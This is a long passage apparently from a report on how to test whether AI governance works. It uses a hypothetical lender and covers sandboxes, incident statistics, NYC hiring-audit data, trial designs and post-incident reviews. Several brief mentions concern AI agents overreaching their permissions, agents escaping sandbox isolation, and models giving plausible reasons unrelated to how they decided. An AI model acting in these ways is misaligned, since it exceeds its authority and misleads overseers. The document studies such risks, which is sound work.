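A regulator could show that it had learned from a test by writing down beforehand what it expects to go wrong and what it would require of the firm. Afterwards it would record which expectations were wrong and which rule, guide or inspection it changed as a result. For example, the authority that supervised the lender might find that officers rarely question a refusal, and start asking every lender to run a test with planted errors. If staff at other lenders then caught more errors, the sandbox would have helped people whose lenders never took part. The regulator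 would also have to publish failed tests, because readers can't tell from successful tests alone which warnings it missed.

### Who gets in, and what admission appears to mean

In a sandbox, a regulator learns only from firms that apply and that it selects. The FCA received 146 applications in the first two rounds of its original sandbox and accepted 50, of which 41 went on to test. Choosing firms that are ready and have a promising product makes tests safer and more likely to finish, but the regulator then sees little of careless firms, which may cause much of the harm. The regulator could reserve some places for ordinary products already in wide use, or choose at random among applicants that meet its safety conditions.

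Small firms may not have enough staff time to take part in a sandbox. The AI Act makes its sandboxes free for them, apart from exceptional costs, but they still have to write a plan, collect data and answer the regulator's questions. Three months of one employee's time would be 2.5% of a ten-person company's working year and 0.025% of a thousand-person bank's. Standard forms and ready-made test data would reduce the difference. If the regulator gives participants a lot of individual advice, it should publish the general points, or competitors outside the sandbox will be at a disadvantage.

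Customers may also mistake admission to a sandbox for official approval. A firm could accurately advertise a product as "tested with the regulator" even if the test went badly. The regulator could forbid participants to use its name in marketing, and publish a register of what each firm tested, on how many people and with what result. The lender's exit report, for example, might cover 500 small loans over six months with one version of the model, so the lender should not use it to advertise mortgages that rely on the next version.

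## Why do incident counts and compliance records say little about whether governance works?

After testing its system and adopting rules for its use, the lender will want to know whether the rules reduce harm. The figures it already has can all improve while applicants suffer as much harm as before. These include the number of reviews it held, the share of files that followed the rules and the number of incidents it recorded.

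### Four kinds of indicator

Activity indicators count the work governance staff do, such as reviews. Compliance indicators show how often people follow the rules, and detection indicators show how many failures the organisation finds. Outcome indicators measure how much harm people suffer or avoid. The table shows how each could improve at the lender without any fall in harm.

| Indicator | Apparent improvement | Why harm need not fall |
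|---|---|---|
| Activity | The model committee holds 12 reviews a year instead of 4 | It approves every model unchanged |
| Compliance | Officers give a written reason for 98% of refusals, up from 70% | They paste in the same sentence each time |
| Detection | Reviewers find 30 wrong refusals a month instead of 10 | Nobody reopens the applications |
| Outcome | The default rate falls from 5% to 4% | Officers refuse more people, most of whom would have repaid |

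Outcome indicators come closest to measuring what the lender wants to know, but they mislead if they cover only part of the harm. If the officers turned away 1,000 of the 6,000 people they now approve each month, including 100 who would have defaulted, the default rate would fall to 4%. But the lender's figures would not show the 900 rejected applicants who would have repaid.

Governments use activity counts too. A state audit noted that New York City relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. In reply, a city spokesman pointed to the record number of tools in the latest annual report, according to City & State (2026). That record could mean that agencies are reporting more fully or using more AI, but neither would show that the tools treat residents better.

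### When serious incidents are rare

Suppose the lender expects four serious incidents in an average year. If they happen independently and at a steady rate, the yearly number $X$ follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of two or fewer is

$$\Pr(X \le 2) = e^{-4}\left(1 + 4 + \frac{4^2}{2}\right) \approx 0.24 .$$

With an average of four incidents a year, 24% of years will bring two or fewer even if nothing changes. If a new rule halved the rate, 68% of years would. A year with two incidents is therefore weak evidence that the rule worked, since it is compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from one incident every four years to seven a year.

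The lender would need about 11 years of records from before the rule and another 11 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a true halving at the usual 5% significance level. By then it would have replaced the model several times.

Quiet years are even more common when incidents cluster. If every fault caused two incidents, as when several Waymo cars drove into the same kind of road closure, the chance of two or fewer incidents in a year would rise from 24% to 41%.

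A board is also most likely to tighten governance after a bad year, when incidents would probably fall anyway. With an average of four incidents a year, about one year in nine will have seven or more by chance. The following year then has an 89% chance of having fewer than seven, even if the new rules have no effect. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

The lender could count smaller failures instead. If wrong refusals fell from 400 a year to 200, chance could not explain the difference. But smaller failures are a useful guide only if they have the same causes as the serious ones. Reducing spelling mistakes in letters, for example, would not prevent a payment to a stranger's account. The lender also has to find the smaller failures before it can count them.

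### Better detection raises the count

The number of failures on record, $C$, is the number that happened, $N$, multiplied by the share that someone found, $d$:

$$C = N\,d .$$

If the lender makes 100 serious errors a year and finds 30% of them, it records 30. It then sets up a reporting line and trains its reviewers. Errors fall to 80, but the lender now finds 60% of them, so it records 48. A manager who looked only at the rise in recorded errors might cancel a programme that was working.

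Reports from people can make up a large part of an incident count. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. Engineers, customers and other people reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative-AI services, and automated monitors reported the rest. In Microsoft's other cloud services, people reported only 13.7%. If Microsoft had stopped accepting reports from people, its incident count for the generative services could have fallen by up to 38%, even with the same number of failures.

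Part of the explanation is that 45.9% of the generative services were still in development or preview. Many of their monitors were adapted from tools built for other kinds of service, and users were often the ones who noticed when a model gave bad answers. The monitors also produced more false alarms (11.0%, compared with 3.8% in other services), so a more sensitive monitor can raise the incident count without finding more real failures.

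The 38.3% is a share of known incidents, so it leaves out any that neither people nor monitors noticed. Most of the severe incidents were technical faults, such as slow service or failed deployments, and only 14.5% involved invalid output. Wrong decisions may be harder to detect. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that some failures come to light only if the people affected report them. But an applicant whom the lender wrongly refuses may never learn of the mistake.

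### Estimating how many failures nobody found

The lender can estimate the number it missed by searching twice, using two separate methods. Ecologists do this to count animals. They mark the ones they catch, release them, and see how many marked animals turn up in a second catch, which is why the method has the name capture-recapture. If monitoring finds $a$ failures, an audit of the same period finds $b$, and $c$ are on both lists, the estimated total is

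$$N = \frac{ab}{c} .$$

For example, suppose monitoring found 40 failures and the audit found 30, with 12 on both lists. Monitoring found 12 of the audit's 30, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all failures, there were 100 in total. Together the two methods found 58 different failures (40 + 30 − 12), so they missed about 42. With lists this short, the total could plausibly be from about 75 to 145.

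The formula assumes that the two searches are independent, meaning that the audit is just as likely to find a failure that monitoring missed as one that monitoring found. Often the audit is less likely to find the missed ones, because obvious failures are easy for both methods to find. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If another 60 failures left no trace in the records that both methods use, the estimate would still be 100, but the true total would be 160.

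The estimate will instead be too high if auditors concentrate on cases that monitoring tends to ignore. With only 6 failures on both lists, it would be 200. The lender can make the assumption more believable by having auditors check a random sample of applications without seeing the monitoring results. The auditors should also phone some applicants to find failures that the files don't show.

Both lists also have to count failures in the same way. Nobody has settled whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and Sidhu and colleagues list this among the field's open problems. If a wrong setting led to 50 refusals, monitoring might log one incident and the auditors might log 50.

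Even a rough estimate can correct a misleading trend. Suppose that a year later monitoring finds 60 failures, the audit finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The estimated total is now 75. Monitoring found 50% more failures than the year before, but the estimated total fell by a quarter. That fall could still be due to chance, so the lender would need longer lists to be confident that it was real.

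### When the system or its use changes

Incident counts also grow with use. At Microsoft, incidents in the generative services rose nearly tenfold after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the arrival of millions of users. Dividing incidents by the number of decisions corrects for volume, but not for a change in the kind of decision.

Suppose the lender's system makes a serious error on 1 in 1,000 small loans and 1 in 100 large ones. With 5,000 applications of each kind, it makes 55 errors, a rate of 0.55%. The lender then takes on 10,000 more applications for small loans. The system now makes 65 errors in 20,000 applications, a rate of 0.33%. The rate has fallen by two fifths, although the system is no more reliable on either kind of loan and ten more people have suffered an error. The lender should therefore compare error rates separately for small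 and large loans. As in a rollout, it should also change one thing at a time, and not introduce a rule in the same month as a new model.

### When a measure becomes a target

A figure becomes less reliable when someone's pay or legal position depends on it. A manager who loses a bonus after the third serious incident of the year has a reason to record that incident as "moderate". *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of New York City's law on hiring algorithms, summarises earlier research on this effect, which is strongest for results close to a threshold. In air-quality regulation, for example, researchers have found that both regulated firms and the outside auditors who checked them reported false data. The lender could reduce the temptation by having someone outside the manager's team classify incidents.

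### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York's Local Law 144 shows several of these problems. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced it since July 2023. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may use such a tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify job candidates.

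The audit's main figure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate for the group selected most often. If software advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. US agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, and the city's guidance does not require employers to act on the results, as National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* explains. Every employer could therefore comply with the law while using a biased tool.

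For *Null Compliance*, 155 students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The missing documents do not prove that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used a tool the law covers, or may not have known about the law. Others may have been waiting for an auditor, or may have put the report where the students could not find it. Employers also have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their software, and 23 of the 26 that answered the researchers' questions said the law did not apply to them.

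The compliance rate is therefore unknown. The 18 employers that published an audit would be all of those required to if only 18 of the 391 used a covered tool, but only 6% if 300 did. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched until November 2024 and found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500, but they could not tell how many more there should have been.

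The published results are a poor guide to how many tools are biased, because employers have a reason to withhold low ratios, which regulators or rejected applicants could use as evidence against them. That reason may be stronger now that a state law, signed in December 2025, expressly allows discrimination claims based on a practice's effects, without proof of intent. In *Null Compliance*, only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it.

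Selective publication could make audit results look much better than they are. Suppose 100 employers have their tools audited and half get a ratio below 0.8. If 40 of the 50 employers with better results publish them, but only 5 of the other 50 do, then 11% of the 45 published audits show a ratio below 0.8, compared with half of all the audits.

Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. This can be consistent with the nine in 386 (2.3%), because an audit contains many ratios. If an audit has 30, and each has a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, there is about a 50% chance that at least one will be.

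The ratios are often uncertain because some applicants' race or sex was missing in 83% of the audits. For example, if 45 of 100 women advance, compared with 50% of men, the ratio is 0.9. But suppose another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women whom the software rejected, the women's rate would be 45/120 and the ratio 0.75. If they were all women who advanced, the ratio would be 1.08. Using the first assumption, which is extreme, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. Under a milder assumption, that the missing applicants resembled the others, the figure was 28%.

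An audit may also contain little or no information about the employer that publishes it, because the law lets auditors pool data from several users of the same tool. Auditors can use test data when there is too little real data, and they did so in 16% of reports. At least one audit used scores from a random number generator, which could not show how the tool treated real applicants.

Pooling results across jobs can hide bias even when the data are real. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that the city's guidance does not distinguish between ratios for a single position and ratios across many. For example, two jobs might each have 100 male and 100 female applicants. If the software advances 50 men and 30 women for the first job, and 30 men and 50 women for the second, each job has a ratio of 0.6. The ratio across both jobs is 1, because the software advances 80 men and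 80 women in total.

Tools that score candidates have a further problem, because the law compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this cannot reliably detect bias. If half the men and half the women score above the median, the ratio is 1, even if the 20 highest scores all belong to men and the employer interviews only those 20. (Filippi and colleagues work at Holistic AI, which sells these audits.)

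The city's own enforcement records were also weak evidence. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's first two years of enforcement. DCWP had reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). They also made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% never reached DCWP, so it may have missed most of the complaints people made by calling 311.

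The 32 reviews also covered only companies that had published an audit. A check like this can show whether published audits are adequate, but it misses employers that use a tool and publish nothing.

DCWP accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that it has since gained a new commissioner and a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists. If DCWP finds 50 violations next year, the most likely explanation is that it has started looking properly, not that employers have become less careful. New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) also orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. To learn much about bias, the study's researchers would need data from employers that have published no audit.

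### What a maturity survey can show

Maturity surveys compare how developed firms say their AI governance is with how well they say they are doing with AI. This comparison has a selection problem, because careful firms tend to adopt more governance and may do better for other reasons.

In a hypothetical survey of 400 firms, 59% of those with a governance programme report good results from AI, compared with 39% of the rest. The consultancy that ran it announces that governance makes success one and a half times as likely.

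The same figures could appear if governance had no effect at all. Suppose half the firms are well run, and 70% of those get good results whether or not they have a programme. Among the badly run firms, 30% do. If 80% of the well-run firms and 30% of the badly run ones have a programme, the survey will find this:

| | Well-run firms | Badly run firms | Firms reporting good results |
|---|---|---|---|
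| With a programme | 160 | 60 | 130 of 220 (59%) |
| Without one | 40 | 140 | 70 of 180 (39%) |

Adjusting for size and industry would remove the gap only if those two factors captured how well run a firm is. Causation could also run the other way, since a firm that makes money from AI can afford more governance staff. An optimistic executive who answers both sets of questions will probably give high marks on both.

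Selection can also hide a real benefit. A hospital that uses AI to diagnose patients has more reason to adopt strict rules than a firm that uses it to sort email, and may still have more serious incidents. A survey comparing the two could make the rules look harmful.

The invented survey can show how common governance programmes are among the firms that replied, and that firms with a programme report better results. That difference doesn't establish that adopting a programme would raise a firm's chance of good results from 39% to 59%.

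## Which study designs can show that a governance measure works?

A firm that introduces a second reviewer, a review before each launch or a yearly audit wants to know how much harm would have happened without it. Nobody can observe this counterfactual, because the same applicants cannot go through the same month both with and without the measure, so the firm has to use other cases as a comparison. In the invented survey of 400 firms, those without a governance programme were a poor comparison because more of them were badly run.

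### Four ways to build a comparison

The most direct way to show that a measure works is random assignment. The lender could send a random half of its large loans to a second officer, or give a second reviewer to a random half of its officers. Apart from the rule, the two halves then differ only by chance. The design assumes that the rule does not affect the half without it. If the lender assigns loans, officers may apply what they learn from the loans under the rule to the other loans, as can happen in an A/B test, and the comparison will understate the benefit. If it assigns officers instead, it has only 30 units to compare.

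A review before launch is harder to test because launches are rare. If the lender launches four model versions a year and reviews a random two, there are only six possible pairs, so the two best versions would be picked by chance one time in six. The lender could instead give its review committee ten versions, five of which have known faults, and count how many faults the committee finds.

A stepped-wedge trial works here as it does in a rollout. Officers adopt the rule in random order, and those still waiting serve as the comparison. The lender has to assume that knowing the rule is coming does not change how waiting officers work. The main weakness is that more officers have the rule as time passes, so the analysis has to separate the rule's effect from other changes over the same months. This is especially difficult if the rule takes several months to have its full effect.

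Senior officers who audit a random sample of files each month can compare error rates over time, provided they search equally hard every month. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI developers record each defect, the kind of human review the output had, and when someone found the problem. But those records alone can't show that review works, because staff may review the riskiest outputs most closely.

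The lender can also test the audit by choosing at random which officers to audit and comparing their later errors with everyone else's. The main weakness is that the other officers may also become more careful, knowing they might be next, which would shrink the difference. To measure this deterrence, the lender could tell half its officers that they face a 5% chance of an audit and the other half 20%, and compare the two groups.

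When nobody can draw lots, the remaining option is to compare units that adopted a measure with units that did not, before and after:

$$\text{effect} = (\text{change among adopters}) - (\text{change among the others}).$$

If wrong refusals fall from 8% to 5% at a branch that adopts an audit, and from 7% to 6% at one that does not, the audit's estimated effect is a fall of two percentage points. This estimate assumes that both branches would have improved equally without the audit (the parallel trends assumption). Regression to the mean would break the assumption if the first branch adopted the audit after an unusually bad month. Similar trends before the change make the assumption more believable but cannot prove it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of one company's order to raise productivity with AI, checks this assumption. It also checks whether the effect of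 better models can be separated from the passage of time, as any long study of AI governance would need to do.

### Testing a second-review rule

Suppose the lender wants a second officer to check every large loan application, about 2,000 a month. It divides its 30 officers at random into five groups of six. No group follows the rule in the first month, and then one group starts each month, in random order. The second officer always comes from the same group as the first, so officers who are still waiting get no practice with the rule.

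Serious errors are too rare to compare over six months, so the lender plants 100 known errors a month in the large applications, 20 for each group. An error counts as caught if either officer corrects it. These are invented results:

| Month | Groups with the rule | Errors caught with the rule | Errors caught without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| 2 | 1 | 15 of 20 (75%) | 48 of 80 (60%) |
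| 3 | 2 | 32 of 40 (80%) | 39 of 60 (65%) |
| 4 | 3 | 48 of 60 (80%) | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| 5 | 4 | 68 of 80 (85%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| 6 | 5 | 85 of 100 (85%) | – |
| Total | | 248 of 300 (83%) | 187 of 300 (62%) |

Within each month, the detection rate was 15 percentage points higher with the rule than without it. The difference in the totals is larger, at 20 points, because most of the results with the rule come from the later months, when officers had also got better at catching errors without it, perhaps because the planted errors gave them quick feedback.

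The groups may also differ in skill. The usual analysis allows for both by fitting

$$y_{gt} = a_g + b_t + \theta D_{gt} ,$$

where $y_{gt}$ is the share of errors that group $g$ catches in month $t$, $a_g$ is the group's usual level, and $b_t$ is whatever affects everyone that month. $D_{gt}$ is 1 once the group has the rule and 0 before, so $\theta$ is the rule's effect. Here $\theta$ is 15 points, with a plausible range of roughly 2 to 28. If each step lasted two months instead of one, the study would take a year and the range would narrow to about 6 to 24. Both ranges would be wider if a group's performance swung from month to month for reasons of its own.

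If two officers each caught 60% of errors independently, together they would catch 84%, a gain of 24 points over one officer. The increase of 15 points may be smaller because both officers overlook the same difficult errors, or because the first officer reads less carefully knowing that someone else will check.

### Why catching errors is not the same as preventing harm

If the AI's recommendation is wrong on 5% of the 2,000 large applications, there are 100 real errors a month, and the rule would catch 15 more of them. But if second officers wrongly reverse 1% of the other 1,900 decisions, they create 19 new errors, so the total number of wrong decisions rises even though the rule catches more of the AI's errors. The checks would also take 667 hours a month at 20 minutes a file, or about 44 hours for each extra error caught.

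Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than real ones. The harm from real errors ranges from minor damage to leaving an applicant without a home.

To learn about harm, the lender would have to ask senior officers to judge a random sample of final decisions without knowing which had gone to a second officer. Detecting a fall in wrong decisions from 9% to 8% takes about 13,000 files in each group, by the formula for A/B tests, and the two groups together would need 13 months of large applications. The lender can use the planted errors to find out much sooner whether the rule is worth that longer study.

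### Random safety inspections

Other regulators have measured effects on harm directly. The obstacle with workplace inspections is that inspectors often go where there has just been an accident or a complaint. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that ordinary comparisons of inspected and uninspected workplaces can therefore be highly inaccurate. (OSHA is the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration.)

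California's safety agency chose some of its inspections at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 others. Injury rates fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 17.7), and the cost of injuries fell by 26% (8.3 to 51.3). They found no evidence of lost jobs, lower sales or more closures. The injury figures came from workers' compensation claims, so they did not depend on what inspectors found.

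Although the agency chose which workplaces to inspect at random, the researchers did not have the list it had drawn them from, so they matched each inspected workplace with a similar firm in the same industry and region. The US Department of Labor's review of the study, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, therefore classes it as nonexperimental and rates its causal evidence as moderate. Injury trends in the two groups had been similar before the inspections, which supports the comparison.

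The same researchers later studied a federal programme that used a true lottery to select from 13,251 hazardous workplaces for inspection. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, which supported the work, reports that the selected workplaces had 3% fewer serious injuries over the inspection year and the next three. The result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). Inspectors visited only about 80% of the selected workplaces and later visited 24% of the others, which made the two groups more alike. The published paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimates that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. At about $3,400 per inspection, that is around $1,400 per injury prevented.

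They also used the lottery to work out where inspections did the most good, and estimated that better targeting could have prevented up to twice as many injuries. A lender could use its own trial similarly to reserve second reviews for the files where they prevent the most errors.

### Paying auditors to tell the truth

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must commission a yearly environmental audit. They used to choose and pay the auditor themselves. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change this for a random half of 473 plants (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). For two years, those plants were assigned auditors at random, and a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements without warning. In the second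 year, more accurate auditors earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of ordinary plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the engineers found that 59% did. An audit typically cost about 24,000 rupees, less than proper measurements would have cost. Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest people.

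Actual pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants. Duflo and colleagues measured it in a separate survey about six months after the last audits. If they had relied on the audit reports, they would have concluded that the reform made pollution worse, because honest auditors reported higher readings.

The plants got all four changes together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues also caution that the result may not apply to other sectors or countries.

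### What carries over to AI

New York could try a similar reform of its bias audits for hiring software. It could assign auditors to employers at random, pay the auditors from a common fund and have someone else repeat a fifth of the audits. The repeat audits would need the same applicants' data and the same version of the software, which the supplier might have updated in the meantime.

Even if audits were more honest, they might not reduce bias. Gujarat's regulator had limits to enforce, and in the year before the experiment it had the water or electricity cut off at about one plant in ten. New York's law does not require employers to act on a bad result, so a truthful audit would put less pressure on them.

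Researchers would also need a record of harm that does not depend on the audit. Workplace injuries appear in compensation claims, and anyone with the right equipment can measure factory smoke. But wrongly rejected job applicants may never complain, so somebody would have to review a random sample of rejections. The effect of the federal inspections was barely detectable across 13,000 workplaces, so most firms would have to run the same trial together to measure a similar reduction in serious harm.

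Even a large trial covers only the conditions in which it took place. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) makes this point about AI-assisted diagnosis, where a good result applies to the model, clinicians and workflow tested. If the lender finds that second review works with experienced officers, another lender with new staff would need a reason to expect the same result.

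### Experiments on AI governance itself

Trials like those in California and Gujarat are hard to find for AI. Seven searches of arXiv, a public archive of research papers, and one web search turned up no study that randomly assigned AI audits, review boards or oversight duties to organisations and then measured harm. Such a study may exist, because the searches were cut short and six of the arXiv searches covered only 2025 onwards.

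Several recent papers suggest that little research tests AI governance measures in practice. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) says that work on governing clinical AI is mostly theoretical and that empirical implementations "remain rare". *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) says that most research on oversight is either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines its subject as the effect of having or using AI, which leaves out the effect of rules about AI.

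The closest thing to a trial of a governance rule is a study of permissions for AI agents. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested participants on a simulated day of 18 agent actions, some of which went too far. One group decided on each action when the agent asked for permission, and another wrote four rules beforehand. In the initial sample, the written rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case decisions (9.8 to 40.2). A firm might have expected the opposite, which is a good reason to test such rules. However, only 16 people in that sample wrote rules, and those who decided case by case still approved 40% of the overreaching actions they saw.

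How researchers score outcomes can favour the safeguard. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) compares AI research projects with and without human approval over 280 runs. Three experts judged the runs without knowing which version they were reading. If the human refuses to publish because of a design flaw, the run counts as a success. This makes sense if the aim is to stop bad papers, but it doesn't count sound projects that are refused against the safeguard. For example, if 30 of 100 runs were flawed and a cautious human refused 60, including 25 of the flawed ones, the failure rate would fall from 30% to 5% even though the human had also refused 35 sound projects.

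Studies of documentation measure outcomes even further removed from harm. In work with 181 developers, designers and media professionals, *RiskRAG* (2025) found that a tool that writes risk reports for AI models encouraged more cautious choices of model. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) tested a short summary of an AI system's risks and benefits on 235 people and found that it communicated them effectively. Neither result shows that the documentation reduced harm. An earlier review, *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024), found that researchers mostly tested whether such tools were easy to use. Only four of the publications it covered directly discussed whether the tools worked.

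In the hiring and lending experiment, professionals followed the fair model as often as the discriminatory one, and the fair model reduced gender bias without eliminating it (EU Policy Lab, 2025). This suggests that a firm may sometimes do more good by fixing the model than by adding a reviewer, although people may decide differently outside an experiment.

Regulators could create demand for better evidence. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight that aims to prevent or minimise risks. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) predicts that compliance tests will range from simple checklists to measuring whether oversight works. The lender could pass a checklist by showing that officers have an override button, but to pass an empirical test it would have to show how many errors they catch.

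### Simulated effects

Simulations are cheaper than trials and put nobody at risk. *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* (2026) simulates 10,000 decisions in each of 200 runs and compares two rules for choosing which ones to automate. The first rule uses only the model's confidence, while the second also uses governance factors such as the decision's impact. Both automate the same share of decisions, which makes the comparison fair. Among the automated decisions, the second rule produces 28.5% fewer errors than the first.

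That figure follows from the distributions the researcher chose for confidence and impact. It shows that the rule would work under conditions like the simulated ones, but real reviewers also get tired, and real managers find ways round rules. According to the paper, other conditions could change the result, and firms should test thresholds on past cases and in shadow deployments before using them.

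A further problem with simulations that use language models to represent people is that the model can assume a measure works. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, had a model rewrite stories about AI harms as if certain policies were in force, then score how severe and widespread the harm seemed. For political manipulation alone there were 31 possible actions, or more than two billion combinations, too many to test in trials. Barnett and colleagues state that the scores reflect how harmful ordinary people would find each story, not actual harm, so a warning label will score well if the model writes a story in which it works.

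Simulations are most useful for deciding what to test. *Toward an AI-Powered Computational Testbed for Workforce Policy* (2026) proposes using simulated employees to narrow a firm's options before a rollout, partly because field experiments are expensive and run mostly by large firms. The lender could simulate ten versions of its second-review rule and try the two most promising on its officers. If the simulation predicts that detection will rise by 25 points and the officers' detection rises by 15, the lender learns how far to trust the next prediction.

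### Is it wrong to withhold a safeguard?

A second review might catch an error that would otherwise lead a lender to refuse someone a loan. Giving only some applicants that protection can seem unfair, particularly when they are chosen at random.

The objection is strongest when people have good reason to think that the safeguard works and that the harm it prevents is severe. A firm should not remove the isolation check from half of its sandbox tests to measure how many agents escape. Similarly, the lender should keep blocking payments to mismatched accounts in every case.

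Until a rule has been tested, the lender does not know which group is better off. On the invented figures above, introducing second review in steps instead of all at once would let through about 45 real errors that the rule would have caught, but it would spare about 57 applicants a wrong reversal. Babwah Brennen and Perault (2024), in *Experimenting with experimentation*, cite a similar argument from the Alliance for Useful Evidence, a British non-profit, that introducing an untested policy is itself an arbitrary experiment, from which nobody learns whether it does more harm than good.

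Organisations often lack the capacity to apply a safeguard everywhere at once. OSHA could not inspect every hazardous workplace, and the lender may be able to train only six officers a month. Choosing by lottery is then at least as fair as starting with whichever team asks first, and in a stepped-wedge trial everyone eventually gets the rule unless it proves harmful.

Consent is harder to arrange. Babwah Brennen and Perault note that a government can't ask every member of the public before it tries out a policy, and the lender would similarly struggle to ask thousands of applicants. As with an A/B test, the lender can tell applicants about the comparison and later reassess those whom officers refused while their group was waiting. During the trial, officers should correct any real error they find, whichever group the file belongs to.

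Paz (2025), in *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, sees a larger danger in testing governance on AI systems already in use, because firms adapt to new rules and the effects can spread unexpectedly, and recommends simulation first. That precaution is reasonable for a national law that would be hard to reverse, but the objection is much weaker for a six-month trial of second reviews at one lender, because the lender can end the trial in a day.

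## What must an organisation do after an incident to learn from it?

Trials of governance measures are slow and rare, so an organisation also has to learn from individual failures. A post-incident review is a structured inquiry into how a failure happened and what should change. A single incident is weak evidence of how often such failures occur, but it can reveal a weakness that no test covered.

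### The order of a review

Suppose the lender's supplier updates the model on 1 March, and the new version treats any gap in an applicant's salary as a lost job. On 20 March, a woman who has just returned from parental leave complains about a refusal. By then, officers have refused 40 people like her. The lender could respond as follows.

1. Contain the harm. The head of credit risk switches off recommendations for applicants with a pay gap, and staff hold back any refusal letters that have not gone out.
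2. Preserve the evidence. Before engineers repair anything, they copy the model version, the exact data it received, the logs of recommendations and decisions, the system's permissions, and the record of who approved the update.
3. Build a timeline. It should show what each person knew at each point, because warnings look clearer once everyone knows the outcome.
4. Find the contributing causes, including the decisions that let the update go live.
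5. Choose changes that address those causes, and reopen the 40 applications.
6. Give each change one owner and a deadline.
7. Test the changes. Someone other than the owner runs the repaired system on the 40 files and on similar files that the engineers have not seen. The tester also sends a mock alert one evening and times how long it takes someone to switch the recommendations off.

The first two steps can conflict, since restarting a faulty server may stop the harm but erase the logs that would explain it. The lender should therefore practise making the copies quickly.

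### Why evidence about AI is harder to use

An AI system may not repeat its mistake when investigators rerun the case. If a language model reads the lender's payslips and misreads a particular one 10% of the time, a single rerun will probably give the right answer. Investigators need 29 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing the error. One correct rerun therefore doesn't show that the log is wrong or that a repair has worked.

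The supplier may also withdraw the model before the review ends. If it releases a new version every month and the review takes three months, the lender could be testing a version that never handled the 40 applications. The lender's contract should require the supplier to keep each version available for a fixed period after replacing it.

More than one organisation often contributes to an incident. The supplier introduced the fault, but the lender may have skipped its replay because the supplier called the update minor. Each has evidence the other needs, so the contract should also require them to hold a joint review.

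Finally, a system's stated reasons are uncertain evidence, because a model can produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. If the lender's model gives "unstable employment" as the reason for a refusal, investigators can test that explanation by filling the pay gap in a copy of the file and rerunning the model on it. If the recommendation changes, the gap affected it. Anthropic used a similar method when it reran one of its test break-ins with different evidence.

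### Correcting the case or the assumption

The organisational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön distinguished two ways an organisation can respond to a failure. In single-loop learning, it corrects the action but keeps the assumption behind it. In double-loop learning, it also revises the assumption.

In a single-loop response, the lender would add a rule that sends every applicant with a pay gap to a second officer. The lender could introduce the rule in a day, and it would protect the next such applicant. But the lender might have to add another rule after the next failure, and another after that. Li and Zhao call this "guardrail accumulation" in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026).

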